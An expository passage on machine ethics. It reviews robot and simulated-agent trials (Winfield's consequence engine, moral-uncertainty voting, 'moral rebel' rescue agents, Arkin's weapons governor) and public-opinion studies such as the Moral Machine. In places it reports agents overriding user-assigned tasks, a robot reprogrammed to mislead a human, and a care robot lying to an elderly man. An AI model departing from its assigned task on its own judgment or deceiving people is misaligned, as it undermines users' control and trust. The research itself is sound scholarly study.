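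Dennis and Fisher's remedy is to check the machine's behaviour in scenarios where people know what it should do. They checked, for example, that an unmanned aircraft making an emergency landing would use a public road only if no empty field was available. For the smart home, they tried to verify that it would always evacuate in a fire, by day or by night. Such checks can expose a bad model even when the program implements its theory perfectly. But they require an agreed answer, such as that people should leave a burning house, and Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the switch case has none.

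## Trials with robots and simulated agents

A proof about an ethical machine assumes a model of the world, but in a trial the machine has to act, usually many times in a row, while the world around it changes. Many of the failures researchers have found in trials come from acting over time and have little to do with the choice of moral principle.

### A robot that looks ahead

If you see someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement, you will probably try to stop them. Winfield (2025) points out in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that to do this you must be a good person and also be able to predict what will happen if you don't act. The consequence engine gives a robot a crude ability to make such predictions. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used it to steer a small wheeled robot in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, and Dennis and colleagues later model-checked it.

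The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and repeats these steps every half second:

1. Take the current positions and directions of the robot and of everyone nearby.
2. List the actions that the robot could take next.
3. Simulate each action for the next ten seconds to predict where the robot and the others will end up.
4. Score the danger to each of them, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
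5. Apply a rule to the scores and pass the result to the controller.

In Winfield and colleagues' example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four possible actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, the human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
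| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, the human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it selects the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here the human's scores differ between actions, so the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the human.

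Winfield and colleagues note that this rule closely matches Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. They don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical. The part of the rule that protects the human doesn't take the robot's own danger score into account, so a robot following it literally would drive into the hole to lower a human's danger score from 4 to 3.

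In the trials, a second robot, H, stood in for the human. H could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The first robot, A (for Asimov), got each robot's position from an overhead tracking system. A's simulator needed more computing power than the robot had, so it ran on a laptop, at about 600 times real speed. This was fast enough to simulate about 30 actions in each half-second cycle. Each action was a drive to a different point around the hole. A formula gave higher scores to points near A's goal and, when another robot was in danger, still higher scores to points near that robot.

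On its own, A drove around the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A left its route, came close enough to trigger H's obstacle avoidance, and then carried on to its goal. A saved H in every run.

### One rescuer, two victims

In *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield explains that the team wanted to report something more interesting than a robot that worked, so they added a third robot, H2. They pointed H and H2 at the hole from equal distances so that A would detect both dangers at about the same time. In 33 runs, A rescued one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

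In the 14 runs where A saved neither robot, it had enough time to save one. Videos showed that it set off towards one robot, almost immediately detected the danger to the other, and turned. The engine recalculated every half second and kept no record of its earlier decisions. Since H and H2 were equally far from the hole, the calculation did not favour either of them for long, and A could change direction at every cycle until it was too late.

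The successes came from noise. Real robots never start in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment. Sometimes the engine detected danger to one robot a cycle earlier than to the other, and A got a head start towards it. Once A had headed off the first robot, it faced the easier problem of saving one, and three times it had enough time left to do so. (Those three runs also show that the set-up was not always a dilemma in the strict sense, since A could sometimes save everyone.)

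Winfield and colleagues decided against adding a rule for choosing between H and H2, on the grounds that such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering considerations. This is a good reason not to let an engineer decide whether a robot saves a child before an adult. But H and H2 were interchangeable, so the rule didn't have to favour either. It only had to keep A moving towards whichever one it had started towards, and it is hard to think of a moral theory that would forbid that.

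The engine's lack of memory made A unreliable with two victims, but it had made A reliable in the simpler trial with one. The simulator treated H's path as perfectly straight, which it never was, and starting afresh every half second let A correct its predictions as it got closer.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, moved the idea to Nao robots, which are small humanoids. A separate program, the ethical layer, generated places the robot could walk to, predicted what would happen and scored the result. Each agent's score depended on *d*, its predicted final distance in metres from a dangerous spot:

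score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The score was close to 0 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at a distance of 25 centimetres, and almost 1 at a metre. If nobody had given an order and the human was not in danger, the robot maximised the sum of its own score and the human's. Otherwise, it maximised only the human's score.

This was enough to reproduce Asimov's three laws in four experiments. The robot avoided danger when it had no orders, walked into danger when a human told it to, and blocked the path of a human heading for danger. If it had been ordered to go somewhere else, it blocked the human first and then carried out the order.

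Vanderelst and Winfield then added a second human, again played by a robot, who was walking towards a second dangerous spot, and left the software unchanged. The robot went to the slower human, who had more time left, whereas a sensible rescuer would first go to the person closest to danger and then try to reach the other. The ethical layer added up the two humans' scores and chose the single action with the highest total. Any single action would lose one human, so the highest total came from leaving the other as far from danger as possible. A human who stops half a metre from danger scores 0.92 and one who stops a metre away scores 0.999, but the robot takes the higher total however small the difference.

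They had not foreseen this and conceded that one could call the behaviour unethical. They propose formal verification as a remedy, but it would have caught the problem only if someone had thought to check whether the robot helps the most urgent case first.

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield showed how little of an ethical robot is specifically ethical. A Nao robot assisted a second Nao, playing a human, that had to choose between two buttons. The assistant knew which button brought a reward, and it could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either button. When its software valued each action by the human's result, it pointed out the right button whenever the human approached the wrong one. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code so that only the assistant's own result counted, and it took the reward for itself. When they instead put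 a minus sign in front of the human's result, it directed the human to the wrong button. Because only that one line is specific to ethics, a trial of the whole robot mostly tests its other parts.

### Theories that vote

Both of Winfield's robots followed a fixed set of priorities. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, asked how an agent should act when its designers are unsure which moral theory is right. They gave each theory a credence (the probability that it is correct) and a function that scores the agent's actions. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem.

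The simplest world is the switch case with X people on the main track, where X is between 1 and 10. Utilitarianism scores the outcome by the number of people harmed, so diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. The version of deontology used here counts only harm the agent causes, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0.

The obvious method is to multiply each theory's scores by its credence and add them up. Suppose that five people are on the track and *c* is the credence in utilitarianism. Diverting the trolley then wins if 4*c* is greater than 1 − *c*, so *c* must be above 0.2. But deontology has no natural unit. If its score for diverting were −10 instead of −1, it would rank the options the same way, but *c* would have to be above 0.71. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that there is no fact about which scale is correct, so they looked for voting rules that give each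 theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever its scale.

The first rule, Nash voting, gives every theory the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions and multiplies those votes by the theory's credence. Each theory has its own neural network, which learns how best to use the votes. When there is only one decision, both networks learn to put all their votes on the option their theory ranks highest, so the theory with the higher credence always wins, whether ten lives are at stake or two. If the agent faces two trolley problems in a row and doesn't know the stakes of the second, the networks learn to save votes for more important decisions, which partly solves the problem.

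Nash voting also fails to find compromises. In another world, the agent can let the trolley hit X people, divert it towards two people, or push a large man in front of it. These options score −X, −2 and −1 under utilitarianism, and 0, −1 and −4 under deontology. Diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise if the credences in the two theories are close, because it avoids the worst result for each theory, but Nash voting practically never chose it.

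The second rule, variance voting, doesn't let the theories vote tactically. It calculates each theory's votes directly from its scores:

vote for an action = credence × (score of the action − average score of all actions) / σ

Here σ measures the spread of the theory's scores, averaged over the situations the agent meets. A theory's vote is therefore stronger when more than usual is at stake. If the agent made a single choice in each trolley problem, it would need a credence of about 0.57 in utilitarianism to divert the trolley from five people, but only about 0.37 to divert it from ten. Variance voting also chose the compromise in the three-option world.

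A weakness of variance voting appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that harms a huge number of people. Utilitarianism scores it −300 and deontology −10, so neither would choose it. But adding it makes utilitarianism's σ about 54 times as large and deontology's only 9 times as large, which weakens the utilitarian vote on all the other actions. In the single-choice version, the credence in utilitarianism needed to save the five rises from 0.57 to about 0.89. In the experiments, the agent never took the doomsday action, but adding it often made the agent do nothing instead of diverting the trolley.

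The agent could discard options that every theory rejects, but even a very small credence in a third theory that favours doomsday would bring that option back. The difficulty may be unavoidable, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if a voting rule doesn't use chance, it can ignore irrelevant options and respect unanimous preferences only if one voter dictates the result. Introducing chance, for example by picking a theory at random to decide, is worse. If the agent has even 0.1 percent credence in a theory that favours doomsday and draws often enough, it will eventually press the button.

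The doomsday result shows that a morally uncertain agent's choice between two options can depend on what other options the designers happened to include, so anyone who tests machines on dilemmas has reason to be careful about the list of options.

Another failure came from the learning method. In the fourth world, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him. The lie doesn't matter under utilitarianism, and under deontology it is wrong, though not nearly as bad as pushing. Lying and then not pushing is therefore pointless under both theories, but agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method, often did this. Q-learning estimated the value of the lie for utilitarianism as if utilitarianism would also control the next step. Utilitarianism therefore voted heavily for the lie, and deontology then outvoted it on the push. Ecoffet and Lehman largely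 removed the problem by training each theory's value estimates on what the agent actually did next.

The researchers ran each experiment only once. Nash voting in particular was often unstable during training, and in such cases they presented the snapshot they judged most representative. Their evidence is enough to show that these failures happen, but it is a weak basis for estimating how often they would happen elsewhere.

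### An order, a rule and other people in need

The most detailed comparison of whole agents is *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026), which studies agents that may depart from an assigned task on moral grounds. The simulation is a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims, a safe haven in one corner and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells. A user orders a rescue vehicle to save a particular victim. The vehicle can carry two people, and each victim can wait 45 time units for pickup. Entering a hazard zone violates a norm.

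All the agents start with the same plan for the assigned rescue. They differ in the rules by which they may change it along the way, which Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call repair rules:

- The amoral agent never changes the plan.
- The utilitarian agent looks for other victims within five cells whenever it is about to move and has room. If picking one up would raise its utility, it does so and then rebuilds the rest of the plan. It may cross hazard zones on the way, but doesn't divert to a victim who is inside one.
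- The deontic agent compares its next action with the alternatives and substitutes one that keeps it out of a hazard zone. It doesn't look for other victims.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent makes the same kind of diversions as the utilitarian one, but also stays out of hazard zones.
- The dutiful agent adds a further condition. It diverts only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time, and only once per mission.

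The utility of a state is

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carried − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

where the first three terms count victims. In an illustrative case, the user assigns John, and the vehicle passes near Sheila on the way. The utilitarian agent drives through a hazard zone to collect Sheila, and John's time runs out. The utilitarian-deontic agent takes a safe route to Sheila and loses John too. The deontic agent goes around the hazards and saves only John. The dutiful agent works out that a detour to Sheila would cost John's life, so it saves John first and then picks up a third victim, Max.

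Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran every agent on the same 1,000 random grids under two conditions. In one, moving into a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. In the other, it took no extra time but still counted as a violation.

| Agent | Enters hazard zones | Assigned victim saved, hazards slow the vehicle | Assigned victim saved, hazards don't slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | yes | 72.6% | 100% |
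| Utilitarian | yes | lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | never | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | never | low | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | never | 81.2% | 81.1% |

When hazards slowed the vehicle, the dutiful agent rescued the most people, followed by the utilitarian-deontic agent, the utilitarian agent and, far behind, the amoral agent. The utilitarian agent committed the most violations and took the longest. When hazards did not slow the vehicle, the dutiful agent again rescued more victims than the utilitarian-deontic agent, with an average of 1.540 per mission against 1.361.

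Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate ingredient of moral behaviour, which an agent doesn't get by combining utility with rules. The results show that the dutiful agent's conditions help, but they are weaker evidence against utilitarian reasoning, because the utilitarian agents look ahead only to the moment just after they pick up the extra victim. The pickup adds 50 points and a short trip subtracts only a few, but the agents don't count the assigned victim's death a little later. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead would count that death as −100. The dutiful agent saved more people than its utilitarian-deontic rival, so the rival failed by its own standard. The limit of one diversion per mission, which only the dutiful agent had, may also explain part of the difference.

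In the last column of the table, hazards cost no time. The amoral agent could not fail in this condition, because crossing the grid takes at most 38 moves and the victims can wait for 45 time units. The deontic and dutiful agents still failed 19 percent of the time. Five randomly placed hazard zones cover roughly 18 to 20 percent of the grid, so most of these failures probably involved victims inside a zone that the agent refused to enter. If so, the dutiful agent abandoned almost one assigned victim in five to obey a rule, even though breaking it would not have slowed the rescue. It still saved more people overall than an agent that fetches only the assigned victim. Whether to enter a forbidden area to save a life is the clearest dilemma in this simulated world, but the designers settled it in advance by making the rule absolute.

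### A veto on weapons, and two proposals

A much earlier system also used rules to make the final decision. In 2009 Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated an "ethical governor" on a simulated military drone. The drone's controller tried to attack every enemy target it identified, but the governor checked each attack first. It allowed an attack only if the rules of engagement required it and it violated no prohibition, such as the ban on striking hospitals. The governor then searched for the weapon and release point that would harm the fewest bystanders, and blocked the attack if the expected harm was still too great for the importance of the target.

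Arkin's team described two scenarios in detail. In the first, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In the second, a convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and allowed the attack. The team used hypothetical weapon data and assumed that the drone could already distinguish soldiers from civilians.

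Since prohibitions always outrank obligations, the drone can comply with its governor's rules by holding fire. A rescue robot has no such safe default, because people fall into the hole if it does nothing. A veto is therefore a good way to stop a machine from doing harm, but it would not have helped Winfield's robot choose between H and H2.

Other well-known designs were mostly proposals. Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, described how moral decisions might work in LIDA, a general model of human cognition. In LIDA, groups of processes compete for attention five to ten times a second. The system broadcasts the winner's content to all the other processes, which helps it select the next action. A quick moral reaction might take one cycle, while working through a dilemma would take many, with both feelings and rules influencing the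 result. Wallach and colleagues reported no trial and stated that no existing computer system could make sophisticated moral decisions.

Muntean and Howard (2016), in *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, proposed an agent that learns from data about how people behave and classifies actions as right, wrong or neutral. They favoured neuroevolution, in which a program repeatedly varies a population of neural networks and keeps the ones that do best. Howard and Muntean's companion chapter, *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), applies the model to an example about who gets a place in a lifeboat. They wrote and ran code for the chapter and offered it to readers along with the data, but the chapter assesses the example only briefly, so it is more of an illustration of how such an agent might work than a test.

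### What a small world can show

Testing in small worlds is a good way to expose bad designs. If a voting rule lets an irrelevant option change the decision in a world with three options, nobody should trust it in a world with thousands. The two-victim trials are useful for the same reason. Both teams could see that their robot had done badly without settling any controversial question in ethics, because it is clearly wrong to save nobody when you could save someone, or to leave the most urgent case for last.

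Success in a small world is much weaker evidence, because the designers have already done the difficult parts. Winfield's robot didn't have to recognise a hole, work out that falling into one is bad, or deal with real people. H drove roughly straight ahead and swerved when A came close, much as the simulator predicted, because the same team had programmed both H and the simulator. A person might stop to ask what the robot was doing, or step around it and still fall in.

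Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge that their repair rules refer to victims and hazard zones, so any new setting would need new rules. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest starting with narrow applications, such as a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. The robot would keep reminding the patient as long as the benefit of the medicine, or the harm of skipping it, was above some threshold. Their architecture could handle this, but a health worker or a database would have to supply the figures for benefit and harm, and somebody would have to set the threshold. In 2025 Winfield wrote that there were still no ethical robots in the real world and that he expected none for some years.

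Engineers who don't want to make such moral choices themselves can ask other people. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran, Arkin and colleagues (2022) did this for a robot that helps an older adult sort pills or plays a game with a child. They asked ordinary adults what they thought was right and had ethics experts apply formal theories to the same situations. When the older adult was sorting badly, the ordinary adults were wary of letting the robot deceive that person about the pills, where a mistake could be dangerous, and most of the theories also weighed against it.

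## Surveys and experiments on what people want a machine to do

The largest attempt to find out what the public wants from an ethical machine is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions about unavoidable crashes involving self-driving cars, made by visitors from 233 countries and territories. They argued that engineers and ethicists should not settle such cases among themselves, because even a rule that every ethicist endorsed would be useless if the public disliked it and refused to use the cars.

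### How the site generated its dilemmas

In every dilemma the car's brakes have failed, and it can either stay on course or swerve. Each option kills one group of characters and spares the other. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the passengers, who are a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor must click on whichever of the two outcomes they prefer.

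A visitor who spares the passengers in this example may care about the boy's age, the pedestrians' offence or the safety of people inside the car. One answer can't distinguish these motives, so the site varied the features at random over millions of answers. A session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them tested six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each:

- humans or pets;
- more or fewer characters;
- younger or older characters;
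- women or men;
- athletic or overweight characters;
- characters of higher or lower social status.

The thirteenth dilemma was completely random. In every dilemma, the software also chose at random which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, the six contrasts allow 1,421,927 line-ups of characters. The other three features combine in 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 ways, which gives about 26 million possible dilemmas.

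The two groups in a contrast were often closely matched. In a gender dilemma, for instance, a girl and a female doctor might face a boy and a male doctor. In a dilemma about numbers, the larger group contained the same characters as the smaller one, plus up to four more.

To estimate how much each feature mattered, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a standard method for separating the influence of features that vary together. The calculation for age is:

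effect of age = share of younger groups that visitors spared − share of older groups that visitors spared

The site assigned the other features at random, so their effects should cancel out. Every age dilemma sets a younger group against an older one, so the shares of dilemmas in which visitors spared each group add up to 1. The effect of age is the difference between these two shares, and 0 would mean an even split. It was 0.49, which means that visitors spared the younger group about three times in four.

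### What visitors preferred

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured pedestrians who were crossing legally, and to a lesser degree women, athletic people and people of high status. They slightly preferred staying on course, by 53 to 47 (an effect of 0.06). Awad and colleagues also compared individual characters, and found that visitors spared criminals less often than dogs, and were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult and 16 points less likely to spare a cat than an adult.

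The sizes of these effects depend on which dilemmas the site showed. In the gender dilemmas, one group was always female and the other always male. If the site had often shown two groups of the same gender, gender could not have influenced those choices, and its average effect would have been smaller. Awad and colleagues expected that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, while the effect of numbers would stay the same. The figure of 0.49 therefore describes how people choose when the groups differ in age, not how much age would matter across crashes in general.

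The participants had all chosen to visit a website about driverless cars. Of the 2.3 million visitors, nearly half a million completed a survey about themselves. About 70 percent of these were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the census on age, gender, income and education, and only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed much. This is reassuring about the mix of people, but reweighting assumes that an older woman who visits such a site thinks like one who doesn't. The researchers themselves called this a strong assumption.

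Differences between individuals were small. Splitting the visitors by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion never reversed a preference. Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and used an algorithm to group those with similar preferences. It produced three clusters:

| Cluster | Examples | How it differed from the others |
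|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | no single preference stood out as strongly |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | stronger preference for the young, women, athletic people and people of high status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

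The three clusters have broadly the same preferences and differ mainly in how strongly people hold them. Several preferences also varied with conditions in the country. People from more individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the greater number. People from countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people from countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing the rich over the poor.

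Awad and colleagues compared the results with the guidelines that a German ethics commission issued for driverless cars in 2017. The commission put human life above animal life, as most visitors did. But it also prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data.

### An option to treat people equally

The conflict with the German guidelines may be partly due to the format. A visitor who thinks a car should ignore gender cannot say so, because the only choices are to kill the women or the men. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered by adding an option to ignore gender.

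Bigman and Gray recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. In one condition, people had to say which of two groups a driverless car should kill to save the other. In the second condition, they could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. Bigman and Gray asked about each feature, such as age, gender or status, separately.

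When people had to choose whom to save, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine results. For example, 87.7 percent chose to save women over men. But when equal treatment was an option, 97.9 percent chose it for gender. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

These numbers are compatible because a forced choice records which way people lean but not how strongly. Someone who thinks men's and women's lives count equally still has to choose between them, and a slight inclination is enough to decide the answer. If most people share that inclination, the responses will show a large majority for a policy that hardly anyone wants.

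Bigman and Gray ran a second study with 843 Americans because "treat equally" sounds more pleasant than "kill". The third option was now blunter: the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. In a third study, 89.9 percent of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car had to swerve, to one that also considered age, gender and status.

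Awad and colleagues replied to Bigman and Gray that visitors to the Moral Machine could ignore a feature. Every dilemma varied at least two things, so someone who thought age irrelevant could always decide by something else, such as whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. If millions of people had done this, the measured effect of age would have been close to zero. They also objected to the wording of the third option, arguing that it could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. For half the questions, support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points between the first study and the second, which was worded more bluntly.

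The reply also presented new evidence from sliders that visitors could set after a session to show how much each of the nine features should matter. The midpoint meant that a feature should not matter at all. Among 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, staying on course, and passengers against pedestrians, but not for species, numbers, age or obeying the law. The sliders clearly contradicted visitors' earlier choices only on social status. Visitors had favoured people of high status in the dilemmas, but most often set that slider to equal treatment.

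The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Both sets of data indicate that people don't want cars to discriminate by gender, fitness or status, and that many want cars to take account of the number of people at risk and the law. The main disagreement is about age. Around 80 percent of people in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, whereas the slider responses leaned towards sparing the young.

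Neither method settles that disagreement. Bigman and Gray used more representative samples, but their wording favoured equality. The sliders allowed finer answers, but each started near a position estimated from the visitor's own choices in the dilemmas, which may have anchored the answer. The difference matters a great deal for policy because, of the personal distinctions in the Moral Machine results, only a rule favouring children has serious public support.

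Equal treatment also doesn't settle what the car should do. If one person will die whichever way the car goes, a car that ignores personal features still has to either stay on course or swerve. Bigman and Gray answer that it can decide by features of the situation. This rule is workable, but someone has to choose which features count.

### Blame for humans and for robots

Surveys about cars ask people what a machine should do. Other experiments test how people judge a machine after it has acted, and whether they judge a human differently for doing the same thing.

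*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare how people judge a human and a robot in the same dilemma. Its two online experiments, with 316 people in total, set the switch case in a mine. Four miners on a train with failed brakes will die if it stays on its track, but diverting it would kill one miner on a side track. Participants read that either a human or a robot was at the controls and either diverted the train or did nothing. They then judged whether the choice was permissible, whether it was wrong and how much blame the agent deserved.

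*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, which reviews these experiments, reports that far fewer participants thought it wrong for a robot to divert the train than for a human. Participants blamed a human considerably more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but they blamed a robot almost as much for doing nothing as for diverting it.

People may expect machines to be utilitarian, or they may simply expect a machine to do something. A person who freezes at the switch may seem understandably overwhelmed, but a robot has no such excuse. The mining case cannot separate these explanations, because the only available action also saves the greater number.

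*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 people, on a rescue dilemma in which the agent has to act either way. A robot could rescue either one innocent victim of an accident or two people who had caused it. Participants judged the robot more favourably when it rescued the innocent person. This is good evidence that people don't want robots simply to maximise the number of survivors. It doesn't show that numbers are unimportant to them, since the two options also differed in who was at fault.

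### How well the difference has held up

The original team found the difference again in three further studies. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* reported that people blamed robots more for inaction than for action, but humans more for action than for inaction. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz's *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* then compared participants in the United States and Japan in two experiments and found parallel judgements, with people in both countries blaming a robot more when it failed to intervene.

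Other studies suggest that people do not hold machines to a special standard. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes a separate study by Komatsu in which judgements of wrongness did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a robot, or on whether it acted. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) report three studies of humans and autonomous machines working together. Participants blamed an agent more if it violated a norm, and the increase was the same for humans and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whichever was the machine.

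This result need not contradict the mining experiments. Suppose people think a robot ought to divert the train but a human is allowed to refuse. Then only the robot violates a norm by doing nothing. Blame would follow norm violations in both cases, as Meier and colleagues found, but the norms would differ. Their studies are evidence against the claim that people are generally harsher or more lenient towards machines, but weaker evidence about whether people expect a machine to make a particular choice in a dilemma.

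The way researchers describe the machine also affects the answers. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports seven experiments with short written scenarios. When the text described the robot as though it had a mind, participants held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. After the researchers removed this language and clarified the question about responsibility, participants instead gave the robot more credit for good consequences than blame for bad ones.

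Irrelevant personal details about an AI can affect whom people blame for its mistakes. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises a study of real moral failures by AI systems, such as software that gave photographs racist labels. The researcher sometimes gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. People who saw the AI as having a more human-like mind tended to blame it more, and when they had to divide the blame, they tended to assign less to the company. A manufacturer could therefore reduce its share of the blame by making its product seem more like a person, without making it safer.

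The best-supported finding is that, in the mining case, people are less forgiving of inaction by a robot than by a human. The evidence doesn't support the general claim that people want machines to be utilitarian, and it gives little reason to expect the same pattern with a different machine or a different description.

### Everyday dilemmas with a robot head

Most of these participants read on a screen about a robot. In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, Wächter and Lindner (2018) wanted people to talk to one, and about more ordinary problems than a runaway train. They invited 30 students to sit opposite Immanuel, a 3D-printed robot head that could move its eyes, head and jaw. Immanuel said that some of its robot colleagues had faced difficult situations and asked what the students thought. An experimenter sitting out of sight behind each student controlled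 the robot and played its recorded lines.

Immanuel described four dilemmas. One was the mining case, and another was the lying case that Lindner and his colleagues had used to test HERA, in which a care robot can get an elderly man to exercise by lying to him. In the third, a robot is shopping for an elderly woman who donates her change to an orphanage. The cashier gives the robot ten euros too much and will have to cover the loss. In the last, a ten-year-old wants to watch a film that a parent has forbidden.

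Each student first said what the robot should do. Immanuel then revealed what it had done, which the researchers had assigned at random, and the student rated how much blame it deserved. The table gives the number of students who preferred each option and the median blame rating, from 0 to 100, for a robot that took it.

| Dilemma | First option | Preferred by | Blame | Second option | Preferred by | Blame |
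|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Lie to the man | 16 | 35 | Don't lie | 14 | 10 |
| Film | Allow it | 2 | 80 | Forbid it | 28 | 0 |
| Change | Donate the extra money | 3 | 70 | Return it | 27 | 0 |
| Mine | Divert the train | 24 | 30 | Do nothing | 6 | 50 |

The differences in blame were statistically reliable only in the film and change cases. The students mostly agreed about these everyday cases, citing the parent's instructions or the harm to the cashier. They were less sure about the mining case, and many hesitated before answering.

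The mining result also differs from what Malle and Scheutz found. According to Wächter and Lindner, participants in that earlier work blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing, but blamed a humanoid robot more for diverting the train, just as they blamed a human more for diverting it. The students who met Immanuel imagined humanoid robots, yet they didn't blame the robot more for diverting the train. But only about 15 students rated each choice, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

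Wächter and Lindner then asked which moral theory would attract the least blame. They worked out what a robot following each theory would do in the four cases and added up the median ratings. A utilitarian robot scored 215 points, and a robot that followed familiar rules, such as not lying and not causing harm, scored 60. A robot that ranked basic values, such as conformity and benevolence, scored between 40 and 65, depending on how it resolved ties. Wächter and Lindner concluded that rules or values would suit companion robots better than utilitarian calculation.

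The comparison is less informative than it looks. Of the utilitarian robot's 215 points, 150 come from the film and the change, where Wächter and Lindner assumed that a utilitarian would let the child watch the film and keep the cashier's money for the orphanage. A utilitarian who considered the parent's trust, or how much ten euros matters to a cashier, might do neither. Wächter and Lindner acknowledge that a utilitarian might be indifferent about the money. They also used the same blame ratings to derive the value-based robot's ranking and to score it, so its good result was almost guaranteed.

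Students in the experiment had to choose between two options, but some preferred to look for a third. The students' comments may be the most useful part of the study. Five students advised the robot to find another way to motivate the elderly man, two suggested contacting the parent about the film, and one proposed a compromise.

### Choosing, permitting and blaming

Participants in these studies answered different questions, so the results do not all show what people think a machine should do. In the Moral Machine and in Bigman and Gray's work, people said which choice they wanted a car to make. Malle and colleagues asked, among other things, whether a choice was permissible, and someone may consider a choice permissible without wanting it. They also asked about blame, which people can assign even when they would have made the same choice, or withhold because the agent had no good alternative.

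In Wächter and Lindner's lying and mining cases, whether the robot did what a student wanted made no reliable difference to how much the student blamed it. Slightly more students wanted the robot to lie than to be honest, but the lying robot received the higher median blame. In the mining case, 24 of the 30 students wanted the robot to divert the train, yet robots that diverted it did not receive reliably less blame than those that did nothing. A designer who tried to please the public would therefore have to decide whether a robot should do what people prefer or what they will blame it for least.

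Bigman and Gray note that in other research people preferred machines not to make important ethical decisions. The Moral Machine could not measure this preference, because every visitor was told to choose on the car's behalf. Its data therefore do not distinguish people who think no car should ever decide who dies from people who are comfortable with the idea.

### From public opinion to a rule for machines

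Even a perfect measurement of these attitudes would not settle what a machine ought to do, because a popular preference can be unjust. Bigman and Gray give the example of race, which the Moral Machine left out. If it had forced visitors to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would take this as a reason to build cars that discriminate by race.

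The Moral Machine's results raise the same problem. If people in more unequal countries are more willing to sacrifice a homeless person to save an executive, a car that followed local opinion would discriminate most where poor people were already worst off. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape these preferences. If so, the preference is partly a result of inequality, and it would be strange to use it to justify more.

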